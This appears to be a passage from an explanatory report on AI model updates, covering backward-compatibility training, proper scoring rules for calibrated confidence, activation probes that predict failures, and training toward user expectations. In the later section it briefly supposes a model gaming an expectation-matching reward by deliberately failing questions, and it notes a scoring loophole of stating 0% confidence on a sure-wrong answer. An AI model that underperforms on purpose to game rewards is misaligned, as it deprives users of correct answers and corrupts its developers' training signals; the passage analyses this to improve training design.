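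Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, reduced the role of luck by asking the same two generations of Qwen 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. The newer model was reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. On half of these questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least nine, which is hard to explain by luck. Cacioli reports that shuffling the version labels could produce as many as 254 losses by chance, but shuffling seems only to reverse the direction of some changes without removing any. If a coin toss decided the direction of each of the 560 changes, losses would exceed 299, the paper's cut-off, only about 5% of the time. The test therefore shows that losses weren't unusually common compared with gains, but it doesn't show that they were noise.

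Some of the losses followed a pattern that users could describe. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse at law, so a law student who upgraded because of the higher average would have been worse off. An update to Meta's Llama got worse at physics instead.

Updates to more recent models also introduce new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how well a document matches a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite got wrong 5.7% of the judgments that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had got right, and Qwen 3.0 got wrong 22.6% of those that Qwen 2.5 had got right. For nearly all the model families, these percentages were much higher with a different prompt, so a compatibility score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

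### Training a new version to keep old answers

Developers can reduce such losses by adding a penalty during training. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The backward-compatibility paper adds a second term:

total loss = loss on all examples + λ × loss on examples the old model got right

When developers update a model, they can train the new one with an extra penalty, weighted by λ, for mistakes on cases the old model got right. If λ is 0, this is ordinary training. If λ is 3, such a mistake counts four times as much as any other. A higher λ protects more of what users have learned, but may leave the new model less accurate overall. In simulated updates for three high-stakes uses, the researchers varied λ to show developers how much accuracy they would give up for a given amount of compatibility with the old model.

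Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. When a developer replaces the underlying model, their method trains a small add-on for the new one. Wherever the model in training predicts the next piece of text correctly, the method moves its probabilities towards the new version's, and otherwise towards the old version's.

In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, ordinary training produced new errors on 10.3% of questions about how a short text continues. The add-on cut this to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. Any gain in accuracy will remove some new errors, but new errors fell by 41% while total errors fell by only 24%, so the add-on did more than improve the model in general.

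The add-on worked less well when the two versions differed greatly. For one update to Microsoft's small Phi models, new errors on the same questions became slightly more common. For another, the add-on lowered accuracy on maths problems from 30% to 27%. This isn't surprising, since the old version it copied from had got only 3% right.

Echterhoff and colleagues also want a new model to repeat the old model's wrong answer when it can't give the right one, because users may have found ways of coping with that error. This seems sensible for a mistake that users recognise, such as a date in the wrong format, but it has no benefit for one they have never noticed. The study measured the models' answers, not how people coped with them, so the case for keeping old errors still depends on experiments like the one with Marvin.

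Another option is to keep the old version and send it the questions that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with three updates, sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. The only clear gain was 1.8 percentage points, or three problems, on a set of 164 programming problems, and they chose how to estimate the risk after seeing the results. The old version also gets some of these questions wrong when the new one would have answered them correctly.

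### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model's errors would matter less if it declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong, or gave a reliable percentage for its chance of being right. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading discourages both. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Training on such a test will therefore favour guessing, however low the chance of being right.

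If a scoring rule subtracts c points for each wrong answer, as Vafa and colleagues' does, a guess raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 points. But a single penalty can't suit everyone, because mistakes harm some users more than others.

A percentage lets users set their own threshold, and developers can encourage honest percentages with a proper scoring rule. This is a rule that gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true chance. A common one is the Brier score. If the model states a confidence q, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (q − y)². When the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is:

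p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model minimizes its average penalty by setting q equal to p. With a true chance of 30%, stating 95% gives an average penalty of 0.63, compared with 0.21 for stating 30%.

When used alone, the rule lets a model avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Awarding a point for each right answer fixes this. The reward is then y − (q − y)², and a model that states its true chance p of being right receives p² on average. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average and a certainly wrong one earns nothing, so the model has a reason to give its best answer.

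The Brier score also rewards discrimination. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of questions. One states 60% every time, while the other states 90% on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and is right that often in each half. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average penalty of 0.24 and the second 0.15. Converting a finished model's percentages into observed success rates, as Kaddour and colleagues did, can't improve discrimination in this way. But no reward can teach a model to separate its right answers from its wrong ones if it has no information that distinguishes them.

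Training a model to decline some questions can also reduce how many it answers correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses this for models that answer questions about pictures. Its method leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a veto that can only replace an answer with a refusal. The researchers set the veto's threshold using separate pictures, to limit how many right answers it removes. They measure both how often the system correctly declines questions that have no answer and how many right answers it loses, because a system that declined everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

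Improving a model's calibration may not help its users straight away. *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites two studies in which people who began with an overconfident system kept misjudging when to rely on it, even after it became well calibrated. In the paper's own experiment, people relied on the same moderately certain phrases 49% of the time when the system usually sounded confident and 54% when it usually didn't. Changing how often a model hedges may therefore also change how users interpret its existing phrases.

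### Predicting success before the answer

Developers may be able to estimate a model's chance of success without asking it. As a model processes a question, it produces numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small program that multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results. To train one, researchers have the model answer many questions, grade the answers, and find the weights that best separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The probe can then predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, before the model has written anything.

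In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to compare what is difficult for people with what is difficult for models. They took about 4,000 problems from an American school maths competition, with difficulty ratings calculated from students' results. For each model, they trained one probe to predict these ratings and another to predict how often the model would succeed. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the table shows how closely each probe's predictions matched the true order of difficulty at three settings for how long the model reasons. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

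| What the probe predicted | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The model's own success rate | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The activations contained plenty of information about what students find hard, but difficulty for students differed from difficulty for the model. At every reasoning setting, the probe for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did. The correlation between student and model difficulty also fell, from about 0.65 at low reasoning to 0.45 at high. At least in competition maths, the belief that AI fails where people do predicts failures less well as a model reasons for longer.

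The model also wrote more when students found a problem harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that the length of its reasoning reflects how hard a problem is for people, not the model's own risk of failure. But in their data, problems with longer reasoning also had lower success rates, so a long wait may still be a rough sign that the model will fail.

A chatbot could turn a probe's prediction into a warning beside the answer. The warning's usefulness would depend on how well the probe predicts errors and how many errors the model makes. In a separate test on three sets of maths problems, GPT-OSS-20B got 86.6% right at low reasoning effort and 92.0% at high, but the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The table gives rough estimates for 1,000 answers, assuming that the developer sets the warning to appear on 10% of right answers and that the probe's scores for right and wrong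 answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| | Low reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a warning | 57 | 18 |
| Right answers with a warning | 87 | 92 |
| Wrong answers without a warning | 77 | 62 |

At high reasoning, only about one warning in six would flag a real error, and users might soon ignore the warnings. But a user who checked every flagged answer would still miss fewer errors than at low reasoning, because the model makes fewer errors overall. Greater accuracy can be worth having even if the remaining errors are harder to predict. A more complex probe reached an AUC of 0.76 at high reasoning and would catch about 31 of the 80 errors.

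Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly. This matched the best model's accuracy on one set of maths problems and cost about 70% less. They did not test warnings with users, who, unlike a program, may not always follow a probe's prediction. On-screen advice about when to use an AI had mixed results in Mozannar and colleagues' experiments, but that advice was based on known failure patterns, so warnings from a probe would need their own trial. The trial should count the right answers people wrongly reject as well as the errors they catch.

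Building a probe requires access to a model's activations, which for most commercial chatbots only the developer has. The researchers also didn't test whether a probe trained on maths works on the other subjects that users ask chatbots about.

### Training for what people expect

Of the training methods above, compatibility training preserves the old model's answers and a scoring rule improves the model's own estimates, but none aims directly at users' expectations. Vafa and colleagues suggest training models to match the human generalization function, which describes how people revise their expectations after seeing one answer. They hope that such a model would, for example, no longer give medical advice in areas where it is inaccurate, because people would know not to ask. They left improving the match to future research.

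Their program for predicting how people revise their expectations could supply the training signal. The model would answer one question, the program would estimate what people now expect on another, and training would reward the model when its second answer met that expectation. However, a model can also meet expectations by lowering them. People become more doubtful after a wrong answer, so a model could earn rewards by failing the first question and then the second, and one that was always wrong would be perfectly predictable.

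Training that rewards the model for the total value of the questions people choose to give it would avoid this. In the earlier calculus example, with mistakes costing £10 each, the user lost £120 because the stronger model got 20 single-variable questions wrong. The user would have gained £80 if training had taught the model to decline those questions, or £100 if it had taught the model to answer them correctly. Either change would make the user's inference harmless without requiring the user to learn anything.

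A more basic objection to making AI match human expectations is that, as Anthis and colleagues point out, a person and an AI with the same knowledge may do no better together than either would alone. Suppose a person and an AI can each answer 80 of 100 questions. The table shows how many they get right together, depending on where the AI fails and how the user divides the work.

| | User gives the AI the questions they find easy | User knows where the AI fails |
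|---|---|---|
| AI fails on the same 20 questions as the user | 80 | 80 |
| AI fails on 20 different questions | 60 | 100 |

An AI that fails on the same questions as its user is safe to use and may save time, but it gives no right answers that the user couldn't give alone. Its errors are also the hardest to correct, because the user doesn't know those answers either. An AI with different weaknesses can help much more, but it does harm if the user wrongly expects it to fail on the same questions they would.

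The objection is therefore a strong one against making AI fail as people do, but it has little force against making AI's failures easy to learn. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' study learned the AI's failure pattern when it was simple and consistent, even though nobody naturally expects trouble with small circles. The objection also doesn't apply to repairing failures on easy questions. If the AI in the bottom row stopped failing on its 20 questions, the user who relied on it for easy ones would get 80 answers right instead of 60, and the user who knew its limits would still get all 100.
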